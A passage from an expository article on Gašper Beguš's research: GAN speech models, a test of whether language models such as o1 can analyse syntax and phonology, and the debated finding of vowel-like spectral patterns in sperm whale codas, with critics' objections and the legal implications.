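An obvious objection is that children do not learn this way. In the aspiration experiment, the network went through the same 5,463 pieces of speech about 716 times, whereas children hear continuous speech and see what people are talking about. A GAN's code for *rag* has no connection to a piece of cloth. Other researchers have built models that make such connections. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes networks that learn from spoken descriptions paired with photographs, including one that came to rely mainly on the nouns in English descriptions.

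Beguš replies that a GAN and an infant behave similarly in some respects, but he does not claim that they learn in exactly the same way. He also argues that the differences can be useful. If a pattern appears in a network that has no mouth, the effort of pronunciation can't have caused it. In a later version, the Generator produces mouth movements instead of sound, so researchers can compare learning with and without them.

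He also considers the objection that GANs are too powerful and might learn patterns that no human language has. Drawing on his earlier research, he answers that people can learn such patterns in experiments too, and that history can explain why languages lack them. This is a fair defence, but it means that a GAN's success in learning a pattern is weak evidence about people in particular. Its difficulties, such as those with the Mandarin tones, may be more informative.

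### Testing whether language models can analyse language

Large language models learn from more text than any child could read. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested whether these models can also analyse language as a linguist does, which is called metalinguistic ability. Maksymilian Dąbkowski was at Berkeley and Ryan Rhodes at Rutgers University. The three later revised the paper to cover newer models. The revised version compares OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1 with Meta's Llama 3.1. Of these, only o1 works through a chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

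The authors wrote 30 new problems for each of four tasks, and three graduate students in linguistics graded the answers. A typical ambiguous sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can be about a plaster cast or about expelling a woman. The models had to draw a tree diagram for each meaning, showing how the words group into phrases. Almost all of the models labelled the sentences as ambiguous, but the diagrams were a better test, because every sentence in this task was ambiguous and a model that always answered "yes" would have been right every time.

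The second task involved recursion, the placing of a phrase inside another phrase of the same type. One sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". o1 diagrammed it correctly and added another layer by replacing "Nietzsche" with "the philosopher Nietzsche admired". Such sentences are grammatical but so hard to follow that people almost never use them. In a third task, the models had to show how a word such as *when* moves to the front of a question.

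For the last task, the authors invented 30 small languages of 40 words each. In one, consonants such as *f* and *s* became long between vowels, as in *affo* and *amessi*. The models had to state which sounds changed, what they became and, hardest of all, where the change happened.

| Task | o1 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams of ambiguous sentences | 63% | 33% or less |
| Diagrams of recursive sentences | 87% | about 36% |
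| Diagrams of movement | 93% | 20–27% |
| Where a sound change happens | 63% | under 14% |

o1 was clearly the best overall, although on the ambiguity task its lead over each of the others separately was not statistically significant. It also did worse on one easy question, wrongly saying that 3 of the 30 recursive sentences had no recursion.

Beguš and colleagues suggest that o1 did better because its intermediate steps resemble linguists' reasoning. The comparison can't establish this, since o1 may differ from the other models in many ways. Beguš also told Mounk that these steps are sometimes gibberish even when the answer is correct, which makes the resemblance less certain.

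### Training data and newer tests

A language model might do well on such problems because its training data included the answers. The authors tried to prevent this by writing new sentences and inventing the languages. The new sentences are the weaker safeguard, because textbooks diagram many similar ones. The invented languages are more convincing, especially those with rare rules. o1 solved some problems with unnatural rules, including a rule that voices consonants at the ends of words, which Kiparsky thought the human mind must exclude.

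The linguist Roni Katzir raised a different objection in 2023. He found that asking ChatGPT again did not improve its answers, and argued that extra time did not help it. Beguš and colleagues reply that o1 does benefit from working in steps. This shows that Katzir's conclusion does not hold for all language models, but it does not settle the larger dispute over whether such models can explain human language.

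Stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores reflect what models could do in 2024. The authors also published their test problems, which they expected to be useful only until new models had trained on them.

Models have done less well on some other tests. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Goyal and Dan, based on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which models struggled to work out grammatical rules from examples. In another test, by Thrush and colleagues, models did little better than chance on sentences that refer to themselves. The puzzles may have been harder than the tests by Beguš and his coauthors partly because the latter told the models which sounds to look at. These results come from earlier models, so they do not show what current ones can do.

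### What language models show about human language

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky have long argued that children hear too little language to learn grammar without some innate knowledge of it. Beguš told Mounk that language models have removed the need for an innate program: "All you need is a general-purpose pattern discoverer or recognizer." In the same conversation, he made the more limited claim that the models show what can be learned without machinery specific to language, but not how humans learn language.

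The limited claim is much easier to defend. Chomsky's argument depends on how little language a child hears, so a model trained on far more does not show that general learning would be enough for a child. Beguš is trying to build speech models that learn from about as much data as a child gets, which he says is not easy.

He is also sceptical of calling language models "stochastic parrots", which implies that they merely string together likely words. He thinks that people are stochastic parrots too, in a sense, and that no very simple operation could account for everything the models do, including their ability to reason about language. But he regards the models as engineering products rather than scientific simulations of human learning, which he thinks would need to listen, speak and interact with their surroundings.

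## Research on sperm whales with Project CETI

Beguš could check his speech networks against what linguists know about English, but he can't do the same for sperm whales because nobody knows what any of their calls mean.

Project CETI is a nonprofit that uses machine learning and robotics to study sperm whales off Dominica, an island in the eastern Caribbean. David Gruber founded and runs it. He told Baisas (2026), in *Sperm whales change how they communicate when ships are nearby*, that the project spent its first few years looking for the basic units of the whales' communication. Beguš was working with the project by 2022, when he and 19 colleagues published *Toward understanding the communication in sperm whales*, a plan for the research. His earlier animal research, with Irene Pepperberg, used recordings of Alex the parrot and involved English words.

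Beguš's main whale findings are based on recordings made before CETI existed. The biologist Shane Gero and his Dominica Sperm Whale Project collected them between 2014 and 2018 by attaching tags to whales. Each tag has an underwater microphone and sensors for depth and movement. The tag travels with the whale, so the microphone stays at about the same distance from the source of the sound.

### Codas

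Sperm whales use clicks to find prey by echo, but they also exchange short, patterned series of clicks called codas. Most codas last less than two seconds. One of the most common off Dominica, which biologists write as 1+1+3, has two slow clicks followed by three quick ones. Another, 5R2, has five evenly spaced clicks. Gero's data contain about 22 types, and the two most common make up 65% of all codas. Whales probably learn their codas from one another, and the types differ between clans, so a coda can indicate which clan a whale belongs to.

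Biologists traditionally classified codas by the number and timing of their clicks, which made them look like Morse code. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that the timing is more complex than this classification captured. In 8,719 codas, they distinguished rhythm, tempo, small changes in timing from the preceding codas, and an occasional extra click. Whales can combine these four features, and Sharma and colleagues called the resulting system a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet".

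Press reports sometimes confuse research on the timing of sperm whale codas with research on their vowels. ScienceAlert's *Scientists found human speech like patterns in sperm whale clicks*, for instance, credits a 2024 study with finding that codas sound like human vowels, but that study concerns timing, and Beguš did not co-author it.

### How a network pointed to frequency

The idea that frequency might matter came from a neural network. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (2023), Beguš, the statistician Andrej Leban and Gero trained a fiwGAN on 2,209 codas of the five most common types. As with English words, the network had to produce convincing sounds from which another network could recover a code. The researchers wanted to learn what each of the code's five positions controlled.

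They treated the trained network somewhat like a drug trial. The "dose" was the value of one position in the code. They raised it from −1 to 12.5, far beyond the training limit of 1, and kept the other positions at zero. They did this with 2,500 different lists of random numbers and measured the codas that came out. If *Yᵢ(t)* is a measurement, such as the number of clicks, for list *i* at dose *t*, then the average effect compared with a baseline dose *t′* is

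$$\hat{\tau}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(t)-Y_i(t')\right]$$

Every list gets every dose, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually gets either the drug or the placebo. The extreme values help because each position affects several properties at once within the training range, but one effect tends to dominate beyond it. The researchers call the method causal disentanglement with extreme values (CDEV).

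One position controlled the number of clicks, which biologists already considered important. It also made the clicks more regular and closer together in codas that had more of them. Real codas show the same pattern, although the training data included none with more than five clicks. A second position controlled the average frequency of the clicks. Beyond the training range, raising it by one unit raised the frequency by about 129 Hz, while no other position changed it by more than about 15 Hz. A third controlled how much the frequency varied between clicks in the same coda.

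The result gave Beguš a property to investigate, but it is weak evidence that frequency means anything to whales. Training rewards the network for using any property that it can vary and the other network can detect, whether or not whales notice it. The method also tests only the properties that researchers think to measure. According to Maier's *Listening to the Deep* (2026), the study first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026.

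Beguš then examined the frequencies of real codas. The silences between clicks made patterns hard to see or hear, so he took about 15 milliseconds of each click and joined the pieces. This shortened a five-click coda from more than a second to 75 milliseconds, about the length of a short human vowel. He said on the radio station KTTZ (2026) that humans are a fast animal and sperm whales are "just very, very slow". Without the silences, he could see two kinds of coda in the spectrograms.

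### The *a* and *i* coda vowels

Beguš, Ronald Sprouse, Leban, Miles Silva and Gero published the finding as *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* in the journal *Open Mind* in November 2025. They had 1,375 codas from tagged whales and measured average frequencies in 1,121 codas from ten of the whales. In 724 of these codas, the clicks had one strong frequency band, at about 5,800 Hz. The other 397 had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. The researchers call the first kind *a* and the second *i*.

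The names come from a comparison with human speech. When a person says a vowel, the vocal folds produce a rapid series of pulses, and the mouth and throat strengthen certain bands of frequencies, called formants. The two lowest formants are close together in *a* and far apart in *i*, because the tongue gives the mouth a different shape for each vowel. Sperm whales make clicks by forcing air through a pair of "phonic lips" in the nose, which open into an air sac. Beguš and his coauthors propose that this sac strengthens certain frequencies in the clicks, as the mouth and throat do in speech.

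| | Human vowel | Sperm whale coda |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pulses | Vocal folds | Phonic lips |
| Number of pulses | Length of the vowel | Number of clicks |
| Time between pulses | Pitch | Time between clicks |
| What shapes the sound | Mouth and throat | Air sac (proposed) |
| Resulting formants | *a*, *i* and other vowels | *a* or *i* coda vowel |

Both kinds occur with the same rhythm, so a 1+1+3 coda can be either *a* or *i*. Whales rarely mix the two within a coda. When the researchers classified each click separately, all the clicks matched in 78% of codas, and in another 12% only one differed.

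One author labelled the codas by eye, and a computer program's classifications matched these labels between 79.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the whale. However, the researchers chose the program's settings for each whale to make the match as close as possible, so the separate test of individual clicks is better evidence that there are two categories.

In some codas the frequency also rises or falls from click to click. Beguš compares these to diphthongs, vowels that change as one says them, like the one in *ride*. These codas are rarer than level ones, but in a statistical test, two groups described the data better than one continuous range.

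To see whether a whale could physically produce such a change, the researchers modelled the air sac as a tube closed at both ends. Its lowest resonance depends on its length *L* and the speed of sound in air, *c*:

$$f_1=\frac{c}{2L}$$

In one falling coda, the frequency dropped from 7,827 Hz to 6,397 Hz between the first two clicks. To produce this drop, the tube would have to lengthen from about 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres, which seems possible for an animal with a nose several metres long. But nobody has observed the sac changing shape during a coda or measured it exactly.

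### Movement and depth

A whale's movements can also change how its clicks sound, so the researchers compared the main frequency of the clicks with the tags' movement data. They found almost no correlation with the whale's heading or roll and a weak one with its pitch, the angle at which it points up or down (*r* = −0.26). The correlation with depth was much stronger (*r* = 0.59), and depth could account for about a third of the variation in frequency (*r*² = 0.35).

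Beguš and his coauthors expected depth to have some effect, because air in the sac compresses as a whale dives. They argue that depth cannot explain the patterns, since whales produce both vowels at various depths. A whale called TBB made a level coda, a falling one and a rising one in succession during a single moderate dive. If depth were responsible, the frequency should have moved in one direction. These examples are persuasive, but a statistical model that separated the effect of depth from the choice of vowel would be stronger evidence.

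The tag's position could also matter. Once, TBB and another whale, Sally, both wore tags, and the two tags recorded the same 17 codas. The frequency patterns matched almost completely.

### Length and distribution

In April 2026 Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski, Sprouse, Gruber and Gero published the team's second study, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*. They asked whether whales use the coda vowels in patterns like those of human sound systems. An earlier conference poster, *The phonology of sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) coda vowels*, gives details of the results.

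The two vowels are about equally common in 1+1+3 codas, but *i* is less common in several other types, including 5R1 and 5R2. Beguš compares this restriction to the one on Slovenian tones.

The *a* codas are also longer on average than the *i* codas, just as human *a* tends to be longer than *i*. In at least three of the four whales with enough data, the *i* codas form two groups, one short and one long. Many languages also have short and long vowels. In Latin, for example, *malum* means "evil" with a short *a* and "apple" with a long one, but the whales' short and long codas may not differ in meaning. Pace also varies between whales. The average *a* coda lasted 1.11 seconds for Atwood and 1.28 for Pinchy.

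In the last pattern, the first click of a coda was more likely to differ from the rest when the whale had just switched from one vowel to the other (*p* = 0.002). This could mean the whale had not finished adjusting its air sac. But the first click might also differ if a gradual change in the whale's body or position caused the switch.

Beguš and colleagues conclude that these patterns have close parallels in human languages and suggest that the two evolved independently. It is unclear how widespread such patterns are among whales. Orcas, dolphins and belugas seem to vary mainly the pitch of their calls, and the researchers knew of no report that any of them use separate formant patterns as sperm whales do.

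Mason Youngblood, who studies whale and songbird communication and did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that the sounds can undeniably carry more information than researchers had thought (*Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*). This capacity does not by itself show that the sounds have meanings.

### Doubts among whale biologists

Several biologists doubted the 2025 study when Science News reported it in *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews, who has studied sperm whales for more than 30 years, thinks the patterns could be a recording artefact. A sperm whale click consists of several pulses in quick succession, and overlapping pulses can add ripples to the frequencies in a recording. Two pulses separated by a time *τ* produce peaks at intervals of

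$$\Delta f=\frac{1}{\tau}$$

The first two pulses in these clicks were 3.1 milliseconds apart on average, which would put the peaks about 320 Hz apart. The two bands of an *i* coda are about 2,800 Hz apart, and the click-by-click test was designed to include only the first pulse, so Rendell's explanation does not easily work for those two pulses. But an echo a third of a millisecond behind the original sound could produce the right spacing, and it would have to travel about half a metre farther through the water. The matching recordings from Sally and TBB count against an echo that depends on the tag's position, but there were only 17 of them.

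Beguš told Science News that he had always worried about artefacts and that the team had been very careful. He said they had found the same pattern in recordings that other laboratories had made with different equipment, but had not yet published that work. Publishing it would answer Rendell most directly, because the network and the later analysis both relied on recordings from Gero's project.

Even if the patterns are real, whales may not produce them on purpose. Stephanie King of the University of Bristol thinks the patterns more likely reflect arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed a whale is. Similar effects are common in other animals. Gero agrees that the vowels might express an emotional state, but wants to test other possibilities. His team is recording where the whales are and what they are doing when they make each kind of coda. Arousal might also explain some of the 2026 results,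 since an alert whale could change the timing and frequencies of its codas together.

It is also unclear whether whales notice the difference. They can hear these frequencies well, but Rendell says there is no evidence that they respond to the pattern. The *Open Mind* paper includes a transcript of an exchange between Pinchy and another whale. In 17 pairs of codas less than a second apart, where both vowels were clear, the whales used the same vowel 10 times, which is close to what one would expect by chance. The paper leaves the question of whether such exchanges follow any rule to later studies. Biologists often test perception by playing recordings to animals, and if whales reacted differently to *a* and *i*, that would be much stronger evidence that they notice the difference.

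Rendell calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". Denise Herzing of Florida Atlantic University, who has studied dolphins for over 40 years, objects to the word "vowels" because readers may conclude that whales have something like human language. She says unfounded claims about dolphins in the 1960s and 1970s held back research on their communication for a long time. She still thinks the new pattern is well worth exploring.

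Beguš and his co-authors anticipate this objection in the *Open Mind* paper. They describe "coda vowel" as an analogy, not a classification, and say that the word "coda" marks the difference from human vowels. They also point out that human vowels distinguish words, whereas no coda has an established meaning of that kind. They write that the patterns may have no communicative function.

Beguš has been less cautious in public. He told Spowart, who was writing for the University of California, that the finding suggests "a complexity that approaches human language". The paper supports a similarity to human language in how the sounds work, but not in overall complexity.

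### Ships and the search for meaning

In a study published in *Ecological Informatics* in July 2026, Beguš's colleagues at CETI looked for a connection between coda vowels and events around the whales. They analysed nearly 1,400 codas from 15 tagged whales and used ship-tracking data to identify which codas were made near vessels. When ships were present, codas were shorter and more of them were *a* codas, as National Geographic reported in *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026). The two vowels were also harder to tell apart.

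Beguš said the change might be "the first glimpse of meaning in those vowels", but this interpretation is preliminary. Noise might simply make whales more alert, which would fit King's explanation, or it might interfere with the measurements. An *i* coda has two frequency bands, so if noise hid one, the coda could look like an *a*. Gruber said the researchers do not know whether the whales are talking about the boats or just reacting to the noise. Michelle Fournet, an acoustic ecologist at the University of New Hampshire who was not involved, asked whether the changes help the whales.

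Researchers are also studying which features of a coda identify the whale that produced it. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*, an October 2026 preprint, proposes a neural network that processes rhythm and frequency separately before combining them. If frequency helps identify individual whales, it could carry useful information without working like a vowel in a word.

### Animal communication and the law

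Beguš also co-wrote *What if We Understood What Animals Are Saying*, an article for *Ecology Law Quarterly* about what the law should do if researchers come to understand animals. His co-authors were Gruber and two legal scholars, César Rodríguez-Garavito and Ashley Otilia Nemeth. Rodríguez-Garavito leads a programme at New York University on the rights of animals and nature. The article concentrates on whales but is meant to apply to other animals, from birds to elephants.

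The argument starts from the importance of language in human law. People use language to make laws and have often treated it as setting humans apart. According to an announcement by CHRGJ (2025), a human rights centre at New York University, scientists have already found many properties of language in other animals, especially sperm whales. The argument then turns to what this should mean for animals' legal position.

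The research could most immediately help strengthen existing protections for whales. If researchers can show that ship noise disrupts whales' communication, they will have a better case for limiting the noise. Beguš told National Geographic that the shipping results open "a whole new chapter for protection". A more ambitious possibility is legal personhood, which would give whales rights that a representative could enforce in court. Companies already have this status, so it is not limited to humans.

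One objection is that this approach favours animals whose communication resembles ours. A species that communicates by scent, or hardly communicates at all, may suffer just as much from pollution or captivity. Torrance and Tomlinson (2024), in *If We Could Talk to the Animals*, avoid part of this problem by treating communication as only one possible route to legal rights. Basing whales' rights mainly on coda vowels would also be risky, because critics could use any doubt about the vowels to argue against those rights. The case for quieter ships depends less on the vowels, because noise can harm whales whether or not their clicks resemble speech.

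The research could create risks. TIME's *Researchers are Using AI to Understand what Animals are Saying* notes that people have used microphones, drones and cameras to harm animals as well as to protect them. It calls for precautions and for rules on who can use the data. A system that could recognise whales' calls well enough to warn ships away might also help someone find the whales.
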